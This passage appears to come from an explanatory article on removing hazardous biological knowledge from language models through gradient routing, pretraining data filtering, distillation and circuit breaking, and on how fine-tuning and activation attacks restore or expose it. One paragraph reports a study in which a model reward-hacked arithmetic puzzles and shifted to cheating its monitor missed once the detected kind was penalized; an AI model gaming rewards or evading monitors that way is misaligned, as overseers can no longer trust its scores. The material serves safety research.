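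The gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. That is encouraging for larger models, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Developers usually do adversarial training at that stage. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models.

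Routing has worked in still larger models, but to remove behaviour rather than knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of cheating, and their monitor detected only one. Penalizing that kind taught the model another, which it used about 26% of the time. When the researchers instead routed the detected cases into new neurons and then deleted those neurons, almost all cheating disappeared. Without routing, deleting the same neurons left cheating at about 22%.

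Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. In some early tests, update sizes differed less clearly between removable and retained neurons than Shilov and colleagues had found. In the puzzles, the model may never have learned the undetected ways of cheating, because the detected one already earned it full marks. Ward and colleagues also froze the original model and trained only the new neurons, so deleting those neurons could not erase hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

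### Never storing the knowledge

If the knowledge never enters the final weights, the number of copies doesn't matter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter for the last part of training used a small language model to check the flagged documents and put some harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

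The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what the methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The filtered models were less resistant to attacks that disturbed their activations during multiple-choice tests, possibly because these attacks improved their guessing.

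Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models answered well. Routing probably has the same weakness. Filtering also requires training a new model for each set of abilities. As Anthropic points out, a company that wanted one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues used modules to produce five versions with about as much compute as one training run.

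A developer who already has a model with the knowledge can use distillation instead. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Suppose unlearning has made the teacher give each of four answers to a hazardous question a probability of 25%. The student learns to do the same. The teacher's weights may still contain one or more copies of the right answer, but the student is trained on the teacher's outputs, not its weights. It could learn the answer only if the teacher's other outputs revealed it.

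Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also tests a shortcut called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model by adding noise to the weights, then trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. UNDO resisted relearning better than several rival methods, including SAM, at every attack strength the researchers tried. It takes considerably more compute than unlearning by fine-tuning, but the extra compute is small if the developer was going to distil the model anyway, for example to make a cheaper version. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps, so they are a much weaker test than the one on filtered data.

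UNDO may be more sensitive to redundancy than distillation into a new model, because it has to add enough noise to destroy the hidden knowledge but keep enough of the weights to save computation. A teacher trained with weight noise might keep its hazardous knowledge at noise levels that would erase it from an ordinary model. The developer would then need more noise, and more training to repair the damage.

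### Combining confinement with robustness training

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on filtered data, then applied circuit breaking to some of them, with or without latent adversarial training. These models resisted prompts containing worked examples, and attacks on their activations, better than models trained with filtering alone. Circuit breaking also stopped models from using hazardous passages supplied with a question. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

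This use of adversarial training reinforced the models' failure to answer, so it isn't evidence of whether robustness training spreads hazardous knowledge through a model. The filtered models also had little hazardous knowledge to spread.

Some routing methods include a form of dropout. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues switched on a randomly chosen module for a fifth of the general text, which trained the shared weights to work with or without a module. Shilov and colleagues switched off the biology parts of the model for some non-biology articles. Both steps make general abilities robust to the deletion without rewarding the model for keeping a backup of the hazardous knowledge.

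Ordinary dropout would not make that distinction. It would sometimes switch off removable neurons while the model trained on unlabelled hazardous text, leaving a larger error for the other weights to correct. DEMix is an extreme case, because the removable neurons were always absent for unlabelled text and the rest of the model learned the subject. The effect might be small at a dropout rate of 10%, since most of the removable neurons would still be active for any given passage. Skipping whole layers at random, as some researchers now propose for pretraining, would switch off all the removable neurons in a layer at once and could weaken absorption more.
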